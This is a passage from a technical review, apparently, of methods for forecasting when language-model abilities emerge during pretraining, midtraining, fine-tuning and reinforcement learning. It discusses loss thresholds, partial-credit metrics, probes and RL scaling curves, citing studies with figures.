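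The loss forecast also has to account for the learning-rate schedule. Suppose the loss is 0.03 nats above the threshold at which an ability appears, and a learning-rate decay is about to lower it by 0.05 nats. The ability should then appear during the decay, provided that the decay improves it as much as further training to the same loss would.

### Where the threshold comes from

If a run has only scored at chance, the developer knows that the threshold is below its current loss, but not how far below. The developer must get the threshold from other models that have already crossed it. Losses depend on the text and the tokenizer, so the 2.2-nat threshold can't be applied directly to another project. Du and colleagues suggest measuring every model on the same public text and adjusting for vocabulary size.

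*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reports that Brandfonbrener and colleagues fitted shifted power laws to predict the loss on one dataset from the loss on another, and extrapolated them to about 20 times more compute.

The loss threshold at which an ability appears can depend on the training data, even when loss is measured on the same text. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, compared two versions of the open model family OpenLLaMA that differed only in their training text. They measured the loss of both on held-out text from C4, and the second version began to score above chance on MMLU and CommonsenseQA at a higher loss than the first. An earlier model trained on the same data is therefore the safest source for a threshold.

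Chance also affects when an ability appears. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights, with ten random seeds for each size. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but the training step at which they learned it varied widely between seeds, and some of the smallest models never did. Runs that differ only in their seed usually have very similar loss curves, so a single loss threshold can't explain this variation.

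Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that on some tasks, models trained with different random seeds split into two groups, one that succeeds and one that fails. The share of models in each group changes continuously as models grow. For such a task, a developer with one large run can forecast the probability of success but can't be certain when the ability will appear. A benchmark like MMLU draws on many skills, which may average out some of this randomness and explain why Du and colleagues saw such a consistent threshold.

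### Partial credit

Some jumps in test scores come from how the test is scored. Suppose a model must get all five tokens of an answer right. If it gives each correct token a probability of 0.3, it produces the whole answer 0.2% of the time. This rises to 3% at a probability of 0.5, 17% at 0.7 and 59% at 0.9. The score seems to jump even though the probability per token rises steadily. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023, as Snell and colleagues recount, that most apparent emergence has this kind of cause, and that graded measures such as the probability of the correct answer would show smooth progress.

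On some benchmarks, a model's loss on the correct answers is predictive even when its accuracy is close to zero. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) found this for GSM8K, TriviaQA and the programming problems in HumanEval, measuring the loss in bits per byte. Runs of different sizes and with different ways of expanding the training data fell on a single curve when this loss was plotted against validation loss.

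The jump remains on multiple-choice exams. Du and colleagues found that the probability of the correct choice on MMLU and C-Eval stayed at chance until the same loss threshold, and Snell and colleagues also saw a jump in graded scores on MMLU and CommonsenseQA. One possible reason for the difference is that a written solution contains a lot of ordinary text, so a model can improve its loss on that text without getting better at the calculation, while its score on a multiple-choice question stays at chance until it starts to tell the options apart.

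Graded measures can also improve without any gain in ability. Du and colleagues tried the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to all the options, so lower is better. The score fell before the models reached the threshold, but only because they became less confident in their guesses. Until they crossed the threshold, they did no better than 0.75, the score of a model that gives each of four options a probability of 25%. Lourie and colleagues conclude from several such studies that careful metrics remove some, but not all, of the irregularity in task scores.

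Another way to give partial credit is to score the later tokens of an answer separately. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested checkpoints of the open model OLMo on translation, with examples in the prompt. The model learned to predict the second token of a translation, given the correct first one, well before it could produce the first. Second-token accuracy could therefore be an early sign that a model will learn the task. But in a toy version of the problem, separate circuits produced the first and second tokens, so progress on one may be of little use in predicting when the model will learn the other.

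### Many attempts per question

If the answers are open-ended, a developer can let the model try each question many times. For example, a checkpoint with a 0.1% chance of solving each of 200 programming problems has an 82% chance of solving none if it tries each problem once. With 100 attempts per problem, it should succeed about 20 times in 20,000, and a later checkpoint with a 0.2% success rate should succeed about 40 times. The developer can then extrapolate the trend. If the rate doubles whenever the loss falls by 0.05 nats, it will rise from 0.2% to 10% by the time the loss has fallen another 0.28 nats.

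Snell and colleagues mention such high-resolution measures as a complement to their method. More attempts don't help on multiple-choice tests, where random guesses succeed a quarter of the time and the model's probabilities already give its expected score. They also don't help if the success rate has no trend. In the Pythia models that Baherwani and colleagues tested, the probability of the correct token stayed very small and then jumped between two neighboring checkpoints.

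### Fine-tuning to bring the jump forward

Snell and colleagues looked for a signal by fine-tuning early checkpoints on the task itself. A fine-tuned model leaves chance at a higher loss than one that only sees a few examples in its prompt, and more training examples raise that loss further. They described the score with a bent line:

score = B + A × max(E − L, 0)

L is the pretraining loss, B is the score at chance, E is the loss at which the score starts to rise, and A is how steeply it rises. They let E depend on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

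E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

Fitting both formulas together gives k, α and C. Setting D to the number of examples in an ordinary prompt then gives the threshold for the model without fine-tuning. The most useful data came from the smallest training sets that still produced a jump, which often had a few hundred examples.

They fitted the formulas to checkpoints of an OpenLLaMA model with 3 billion weights and checked the forecasts against models with 7 and 13 billion. The benchmarks were MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, which tests whether a model can tell if a sentence is grammatical. Without fine-tuning, the small model's checkpoints scored at or very near chance on all four. The forecast threshold was within 0.1 nats of the actual threshold in every case.

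To test how early the method works, they removed the later checkpoints from the fit and compared the compute used to reach the last remaining checkpoint with the compute at which the ability appeared. The last column of the table converts the ratio of these two amounts into a share of a training run, assuming the ability appears at the very end of the run. The conversion is rough because the checkpoints that had the ability came from larger models.

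| Benchmark | Compute when the ability appeared ÷ compute at the forecast | Equivalent share of a run |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 | 23% |
| GSM8K | 3.9 | 26% |
| CoLA | 2.3 | 43% |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 | 53% |

Snell and colleagues counted a forecast as successful if it was within 0.1 nats, which is a wide margin within a single run. In the first curve of the earlier example, raising the threshold from 2.25 to 2.35 nats moves the crossing from 69 billion tokens to 35 billion, and lowering it to 2.15 moves the crossing to 159 billion. Many of their forecasts were off by much less than 0.1 nats. On GSM8K, however, one forecast failed even though another made with less compute had succeeded, probably because of noise.

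"Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning" also applied its method to APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. Meta's Llama 2 models solved almost none of them. The largest, with 70 billion weights, solved 0.16% in one attempt. The paper forecast that scores would start to rise about 0.15 nats below that model's loss, or at around 325 billion weights, with an uncertainty range of 250 to 500 billion. No model existed to test the forecast.

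The method assumes that models with the same loss respond to fine-tuning in the same way. Snell and colleagues saw this across their three model sizes. But *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) varied weight decay in pretraining and found models with similar losses that scored differently on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning. Sometimes the model with the lower loss did worse. A threshold estimated with one weight-decay setting may therefore be wrong for a run that uses another.

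### An early sign inside the network

A transformer's attention heads determine which earlier tokens it draws on when it predicts the next one. Baherwani and colleagues took a checkpoint that had just learned a task and copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads into the checkpoint before it. The earlier checkpoint recovered most of the missing performance. So the jump in performance happens when the heads begin attending to the right tokens, and a developer might be able to observe that change during training.

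Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, predicted when transformers would learn induction, the ability to continue a sequence that has appeared earlier in the text. Induction depends on a simpler attention head that attends to the previous token. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, changing only the random seed, and they learned induction between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The simpler head formed about 975 steps earlier, a lead of 15% of the steps taken to learn induction. Runs that formed this head sooner also learned induction sooner, in almost exactly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.977).

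A threshold on the training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning. The models' slight skill at copying before the jump was almost uncorrelated with when the jump happened (−0.03), so a graded score would not have helped predict the timing in this case.

Howe then tested the rule, unchanged, on new runs. It predicted a 300-step window for each, and 19 of 20 runs across two new setups learned induction within that window. But halving the learning rate more than doubled the delay between the simpler head forming and induction appearing. A proportional rule, which multiplies the step at which the simpler head forms by about 1.19, worked better across settings.

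The method can also give false alarms. Howe designed ten runs in which induction could not develop, using a language where the previous token was useful for other reasons, and the simpler head still formed in all ten. Also requiring some early copying skill removed these false alarms. Howe limits the method to small models and to abilities whose precursor researchers already know, which excludes most of what developers want to forecast.

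### Scores that fall before they rise

Some abilities get worse before they get better. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, gave Pythia models unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is Mary, the name that appears once. They counted an answer as correct if the model gave Mary a higher probability than John, so guessing would score 50%.

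The model with 160 million weights started near 50% and fell to 31.7% at step 2,000 of 143,000. It then recovered and ended close to 100%. Its loss on ordinary text improved throughout:

| Step | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.73 |
| 2,000 | 3.14 |
| 3,000 | 2.96 |
| 5,000 | 2.80 |
| 10,000 | 2.68 |

Nine more runs with different seeds, data orders or starting weights all dipped too, to an average of 27.7%. Models with 6.9 billion and 12 billion parameters were also below 50% at step 2,000.

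An extrapolation from inside the dip would have been badly wrong. The last-value forecast at step 2,000 would have been 32% for a model that finished near 100%. A curve from loss to accuracy would have predicted further decline, because accuracy had fallen as the loss improved. Partial credit wouldn't have helped either, since the model's probabilities also favored the wrong name.

A second task had a deeper dip. The models read two facts, such as the capitals of two countries, and had to repeat the first. Accuracy was 56.7% at step 512, 8.3% at step 3,000 and 91.7% at the end. A straight line through the first two points would have predicted zero accuracy by about step 3,400. Dahiya and Blondin found no such dip in a test of whether verbs agree with their subjects.

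Two processes that develop at different times explain the dip in the naming task. Some attention heads learn early to copy a repeated name, and another head later learns to suppress it. The suppressing head directed less than 1% of its attention to the second mention of the repeated name at step 2,000 and 85% at step 3,000. Multiplying its step-2,000 output by 16 still left accuracy below 50%, so the model didn't yet have a weak version of the skill that a more sensitive test could have found.

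A developer who sees a dip can't assume that the score will recover. Dahiya and Blondin also trained two small models on ordinary web text, and both favored the repeated name for long stretches. By the end of training, one slightly favored the correct name and the other still favored the wrong one. The dips in Pythia were over within the first few percent of training, so a forecast made 20% of the way through would not have been misled by them. It is not known whether other abilities dip later.

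### Measuring a checkpoint from its activations

Testing every checkpoint helps to catch jumps and dips, but tests that require written answers are slow. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) replaced the written answers with a probe, a small network that estimates how likely the model is to answer a question correctly. The probe uses the model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes internally as it processes the question.

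A checkpoint answered each training question eight times, and the probe learned to predict the share of correct answers from the activations in all the model's layers. The probe was then tested on new questions from six benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K, MATH, HumanEval, MBPP and BBH (a set of reasoning tasks).

The main measure, AUROC, is the probability that the probe gives a higher estimate to a question the model usually gets right than to one it usually gets wrong. Random guessing scores 0.5. For a checkpoint of OLMo 3 with 7 billion weights, the probe averaged 0.79, compared with 0.58 for predictions from the model's loss on each question. The probe did best on HumanEval, with 0.92, and worst on MMLU, with 0.67.

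Probes trained on earlier checkpoints kept working on later ones. A probe trained at step 200,000 of OLMo 3 scored 0.75 on the last checkpoint, and one trained at step 400,000 of Apertus, a Swiss open model with 8 billion weights, scored 0.74 at step 2,627,000. Each evaluation of the OLMo 3 base model took about 3 minutes with a probe instead of 47. These times exclude collecting the first answers and training the probe, so the total time saved depends on how many checkpoints are tested, and grows with each one.

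Liu and colleagues describe this as predicting the performance of future checkpoints, but the probe needs the activations of the checkpoint it evaluates. A developer can't apply a probe trained at step 200,000 to the last checkpoint until that checkpoint exists. The probe is a faster way to measure a model, but a developer would still need another method to forecast the final score.

A good AUROC also doesn't guarantee an accurate benchmark score. Liu and colleagues damaged an OLMo 3 checkpoint by adding random noise to its weights and compared its real average score with the probe's estimate:

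| Checkpoint | Real score (%) | Probe's estimate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.8 | 51.6 |
| Some noise | 45.9 | 50.4 |
| Twice as much noise | 29.2 | 45.6 |

The real score fell by 21 points and the estimate by 6, yet the AUROC fell only from 0.79 to 0.76. The probe may rely partly on how easy each question is, which changes little between checkpoints. If so, it could also miss much of a sudden improvement.

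A probe cannot learn to recognize success on a task that the model has never solved, because the probe's training data would contain only wrong answers. Even on a multiple-choice test, if the model scores at chance, its correct answers are mostly lucky guesses. The developer would therefore have to wait for the ability to appear before training a probe to track it.

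## Later changes: new data, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Most of the forecasts so far assume that only the learning rate changes during a run. But developers often switch to better data near the end of pretraining and train on longer texts. They then fine-tune the model on worked examples and apply reinforcement learning (RL), which trains it on scores for its own answers. Even an exactly correct forecast of the pretraining loss can therefore fail to predict the finished model's quality.

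### What the late stages add

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes every training stage of a family of open models with 7 and 32 billion weights. The main stage of pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The next stage, called midtraining, used 100 billion tokens chosen to improve math, code and question answering. A third stage used 50 or 100 billion tokens of long documents to extend the maximum sequence length from 8,192 to 65,536 tokens. For the 32-billion-weight model, these three stages took about 47 days, and fine-tuning and RL took another 9.

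To test how much the midtraining data matter, the team compared the final mix with two lopsided ones. The table gives the average percentage score for each group of benchmarks.

| Midtraining mix | Science multiple choice | Other multiple choice | Written answers | Math | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly questions and instructions | 66.3 | 78.1 | 72.5 | 27.5 | 11.9 |
| Mostly math, code and reasoning | 62.5 | 69.6 | 65.9 | 60.8 | 35.6 |
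| Final mix | 66.4 | 77.4 | 73.1 | 57.3 | 31.2 |

The choice of midtraining data mix changed the math score by 33 points, although midtraining is less than 2% as long as the main stage. A curve fitted to the main stage contains no information about that choice.

After fine-tuning and RL, the 32-billion-weight reasoning model solved 80.6% of the problems in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. The instruction-tuned model of the same size from the previous generation, OLMo 2, solved 4.6%. The gap was much smaller on MMLU, where the newer model scored 86.4% and OLMo 2 scored 77.1%. Pretraining also changed between the generations, so the later stages don't explain all of the improvement. But they probably account for most of the gain on AIME, because only the newer model learned to write out long chains of reasoning before answering.

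Qi and colleagues isolated the effect of late data in a model with 1 billion weights, pretrained on 160 billion tokens. After fine-tuning, it solved 6.0% of a corrected version of GSM8K. With 42 billion tokens of mathematical text and 8 billion of general text added before fine-tuning, it solved 21.0%. Training on more mathematical text also lowered the model's scores on general multiple-choice tests, so a developer who followed only those tests would have seen a decline even as the model's math after fine-tuning improved.

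### Trying out the new data on a branch

A developer can measure the effect of a data change in advance by running a short decay branch on the new mix. A second branch on the old data shows how much of the change comes from the decay alone. For example, if a checkpoint scores 30% on a test, the branch on old data reaches 34%, and the branch on new data reaches 52%, then the decay accounts for 4 points and the new data for 18.

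In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's Llama team used this method to judge small datasets. They took a half-trained model with 8 billion weights and lowered its learning rate to zero over 40 billion tokens, with 30% from the new dataset and 70% from the usual mix. They also found that adding high-quality math and code data during the decay improved the 8-billion-weight model's scores on GSM8K and MATH, but made almost no difference to the 405-billion-weight model's. A test on a small model can therefore overestimate how much a dataset would help a large one.

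Ettinger and colleagues made many of these branches much shorter. In one test, they trained on 5 billion tokens with and without two new sets of reasoning examples. The examples raised the GSM8K score from 18.4% to 26.8% and the HumanEval score from 7.9% to 19.5%, but lowered the MMLU score from 55.2% to 53.7%.

Such large effects are easy to see, but smaller ones can be due to chance. For the 32-billion-weight model, the team ran midtraining twice with different random seeds and averaged the two sets of weights. The averaged model scored 2.9 points higher in math than one run and 1.6 points higher than the other, so the two runs differed by 1.3 points. On a set of school math problems with altered details, they differed by about 3 points. A gain of a point or two from a single branch is therefore weak evidence that a dataset helps.

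This also applies to some of NVIDIA's tests for *Nemotron 3 Super*. The team took a smaller model's checkpoint at 24.9 trillion tokens and trained it on 100 billion more, including 1 billion from a new set of multiple-choice questions. MMLU rose from 77.22% to 77.51%, the hardest level of MATH from 78.55% to 79.05%, and AIME 2024 from 53.3% to 56.7%. The AIME gain is the largest of the three, but it amounts to one more problem solved because the test has only 30 problems.

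Branches can test other late changes. NVIDIA's team switched a copy of its 120-billion-weight model from 4-bit to 8-bit numbers at 19 trillion tokens, a trillion before the decay. The loss improved, but the benchmark scores showed no lasting gain, so the team kept the 4-bit format. Later, the team trained the model on 34 billion tokens in sequences of about a million tokens, which slightly lowered its math scores. To limit the damage, the team trained it on another 17 billion tokens, alternating between long and short sequences.

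A late change in training sometimes changes a model's benchmark score without changing its ability. Ettinger and colleagues tried a fine-tuning dataset with and without the special tokens that mark turns in a chat. Including the tokens lowered the GSM8K score from 49.4% to 0%, mainly because the model added them to its answers and the scoring program could no longer parse those answers. Replacing the special tokens with ordinary text avoided nearly all of the drop. Late data can also inflate scores if it contains the benchmark's own questions, as several of the team's source datasets did.

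A branch can also go through the later stages. Ettinger and colleagues tested models trained on their candidate data mixes before and after fine-tuning. The third mix's average score was 1.0 point higher than the first's before fine-tuning, but only 0.1 points higher after it. The fifth mix's average was 2.4 points higher than the third's before fine-tuning and 2.0 points higher after it. The team ran these tests on earlier checkpoints while pretraining continued, and warns that the scores measure progress in choosing data, not how well the final model performs.

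### When the best data meet the lowest learning rate

Developers often introduce their best data just as the learning rate begins to fall. In Nemotron 3 Super's training, both changes began after 20 trillion of the 25 trillion tokens. The learning rate then followed the square-root decay, which averages a third of the peak. The last fifth of the tokens therefore accounted for only about 8% of the learning rate summed over training, so the model took relatively small steps on its best data.

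In *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, Kairong Luo and colleagues (2025) compared training on text sorted from lowest to highest quality with training on randomly shuffled text. Sorting helped substantially at a constant learning rate, but much of the advantage disappeared with a standard decay. They recovered it by lowering the rate only moderately and averaging the last checkpoints in place of further decay. In models with 1.5 billion weights trained on 30 billion tokens, this combination raised the average benchmark score by 1.64% compared with random shuffling.

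So a forecast can't simply add the effects of new data and learning rate decay. A developer who tests new data at a constant learning rate, or with a gentler decay than the main run will use, may overestimate the benefit. The test branch has to use the same data order and learning rate schedule as the main run.

### Longer pretraining and harder fine-tuning

A longer run normally reaches a lower loss, but the resulting model may be harder to fine-tune. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with 1 billion weights, to follow instructions. The checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens then scored over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. They argue that long pretraining makes a model more sensitive to changes in its weights, so fine-tuning does more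 damage to what it has learned.

Qi and colleagues object that studies like this one use mid-run checkpoints, taken before the learning rate has finished decaying. But that should put the earlier checkpoint at a disadvantage, and it still performed better. The objection is stronger if a low learning rate itself makes the weights more sensitive, because the comparison then can't separate the effect of the decay from that of the extra tokens.

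Qi and colleagues avoided the problem by giving every model a complete schedule. The table shows their results for models with 1 billion weights after the same additional math training, fine-tuning and RL. The other tasks cover code, logic, tables and everyday reasoning.

| Pretraining tokens | Math, one attempt (%) | Math, any of 16 attempts (%) | Other tasks, one attempt (%) | Other tasks, any of 16 attempts (%) |
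|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 billion | 18.0 | 45.4 | 27.5 | 65.3 |
| 160 billion | 17.5 | 45.1 | 28.2 | 64.9 |
| 320 billion | 20.1 | 49.0 | 28.3 | 62.6 |

Quadrupling the pretraining data brought small gains in three columns and a loss of 2.7 points in the fourth. This supports the conclusion that long pretraining eventually stops helping much and hurts some scores, which is weaker than the conclusion Springer and colleagues drew. But the longest of these runs had only 320 tokens per parameter, while the OLMo-1B checkpoints had between 2,000 and 3,000, so these runs don't test whether the harm grows with longer pretraining.

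The same experiments show that pretraining loss and fine-tuned performance can be only loosely related. Under the refitted Chinchilla law, training on 160 billion tokens instead of 80 billion lowers the loss by about 0.05 nats at any model size. With that increase in tokens, the math score after fine-tuning rose from 12.1% to 12.8% for the 1-billion-weight model, but from 11.3% to 22.0% for a 4-billion-weight model. One weak run may explain part of the difference, since the larger model scored below the smaller one at 80 billion tokens. Still, assuming that equal improvements in loss bring equal improvements after fine-tuning would have led to an error of about 10 points.

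### Forecasting a reinforcement-learning run

An RL run has its own curve, the share of questions the model answers correctly, which rises instead of falling. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted it with

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / [1 + (M/C)^B]

C is the compute used so far, R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling it approaches. M is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Khatri and colleagues found this fit more stable than a power-law fit, partly because a pass rate can't exceed 100%.

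"The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs" forecasts a model's pass rate by fitting a curve to pass rate against GPU-hours. A model with 8 billion weights was trained on math problems and tested every 100 steps on 1,000 held-out problems, with 16 attempts at each. Leaving out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours made the fits more stable. In the largest test, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the pass rate as the run continued to 100,000. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, the first 16,000 GPU-hours were used to forecast a run of 45,000. Three repeated runs of the 8-billion-weight model gave fitted maximum pass rates within about 0.02 of each other.

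Their forecasts start from a third to a half of the run, and that matters. Here are two curves of this form, each starting from a pass rate of 0.20:

| GPU-hours (thousands) | Pass rate with A = 0.60, M = 10, B = 1 | Pass rate with A = 0.70, M = 15.6, B = 0.91 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.267 | 0.267 |
| 5 | 0.333 | 0.331 |
| 10 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 20 | 0.467 | 0.478 |
| 50 | 0.533 | 0.571 |
| 100 | 0.564 | 0.622 |

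The curves are almost identical for the first tenth of the run and only 0.011 apart after a fifth. The gap grows to 0.038 by the halfway point, where it is much easier to detect, and to 0.058 by the end.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) says that the leveling off usually comes too late for most developers to see. Several groups therefore fit a straight line to the pass rate against the logarithm of compute. In the tests the paper reports, the straight line and the saturating curve both fitted the observed data well. Both forecast reliably up to twice the observed compute in math, but less consistently in coding and planning.

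The table shows why the limit is about a factor of two. A line through the first curve's points at 10,000 and 20,000 GPU-hours is only 0.013 too high at 40,000, but 0.058 too high at 100,000.

As in pretraining, the run with the best score so far isn't always the best one to keep. Khatri and colleagues found that small batches looked better early on, but large ones reached a higher ceiling. Allowing longer answers also slowed progress at first but raised the final pass rate. With small batches, scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving early even though the pass rate on held-out problems kept rising, so a good forecast of the pass rate would not have predicted the stall in benchmark scores.

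Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, forecast from an earlier point, the first 30% of training steps. They trained Qwen2.5 models on a fixed sequence of math problems from easy to hard, using the same algorithm and settings for every size, and measured the share of 500 held-out problems that each model got wrong. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the early results for models with 3 to 72 billion weights and reported an R² of 0.995 at every size.

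That figure is hard to interpret because the same value at five sizes may come from a single fit to all the models. If so, R² is high partly because the models' error rates differ widely, from 44% to 86%. Even then, an R² of 0.995 would mean a typical error of only about 1 percentage point, similar to the variation between repeated runs. The forecasts apply only to math. The same training barely changed the models' scores on code and science questions, and it made some larger models worse at logic puzzles.

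### Why public reward logs are harder

Zhao and colleagues got much weaker results on their Tea Leaves benchmark, which has 150 RL runs from more than 20 public projects. Given the first 20% of each run, Claude Opus 5 reached a skill score of 0.43 and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.35, where 0 means doing as well as the last-value forecast. LC-PFN, the best curve-fitting method in the main comparison, scored 0.13. These scores exclude 17 runs whose logged values never changed after the observed part.

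One reason for the difference is noise. Khatri and colleagues measured each point on the same 1,000 problems with 16,000 answers in total, so random variation in the answers adds an error of at most 0.004. A training log instead records the reward on the current batch, which had 48 problems in their main setup. If the pass rates of individual problems have a standard deviation of 0.4, the average over 48 of them varies by about 0.06 even when the model doesn't change. Averaging many batches reduces this noise, but public logs are often short. In Zhao and colleagues' example reward curve, the noise is as large as the early trend.

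The public runs also vary more, differing in algorithm, reward, starting model and length. Tan and colleagues used a single algorithm with fixed settings, and Khatri and colleagues' extrapolations worked best for stable recipes. In the public runs, the same early curve can lead to different endings, so information about the run should help. Giving Claude Opus 5 the run's settings and description raised its skill from 0.33 to 0.43.

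Zhao and colleagues tested two of the other differences. On a subset of the runs, LC-PFN's skill rose from 0.17 to 0.41 when it was shown half of each run instead of a fifth. Dropping the earliest part of the curve, as Khatri and colleagues recommend, raised the skill of a combination of simple fits from −0.37 to 0.20. Neither change helped GPT-5.6 Sol.

The two kinds of result also use different standards. If a run follows the first curve in the table and the forecaster has seen the first half, the last-value forecast is only 0.03 too low at the end. A forecast with an error of 0.02 would look close to the real curve on a plot, but it would remove just a third of the last-value forecast's error. Khatri and colleagues don't compare their forecasts with the last-value forecast, so their results don't show how skilful their forecasts were.

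Some forecasters did worse than predicting the last value. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a skill of −0.15, mainly because it predicted that rewards would keep rising. This tendency helped on a group of 30 runs in which rewards did keep rising. Another model, with 9 billion weights, was fine-tuned on past runs and given only the curve and settings. Its skill fell from −0.08 to −0.64 as the training set grew from 918 runs to 8,727. A later version reached 0.22, but on a development set rather than the benchmark's test runs.

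All of these methods need data from the start of the RL run itself. Khatri and colleagues leave finding laws that connect RL results to pretraining compute for future work. A developer who is still pretraining can instead try the later stages on a branch of the run, by decaying the learning rate on the planned late data, fine-tuning the result and starting a short RL run from it. This measures what the later stages would add to the current checkpoint, but the final checkpoint may respond differently.
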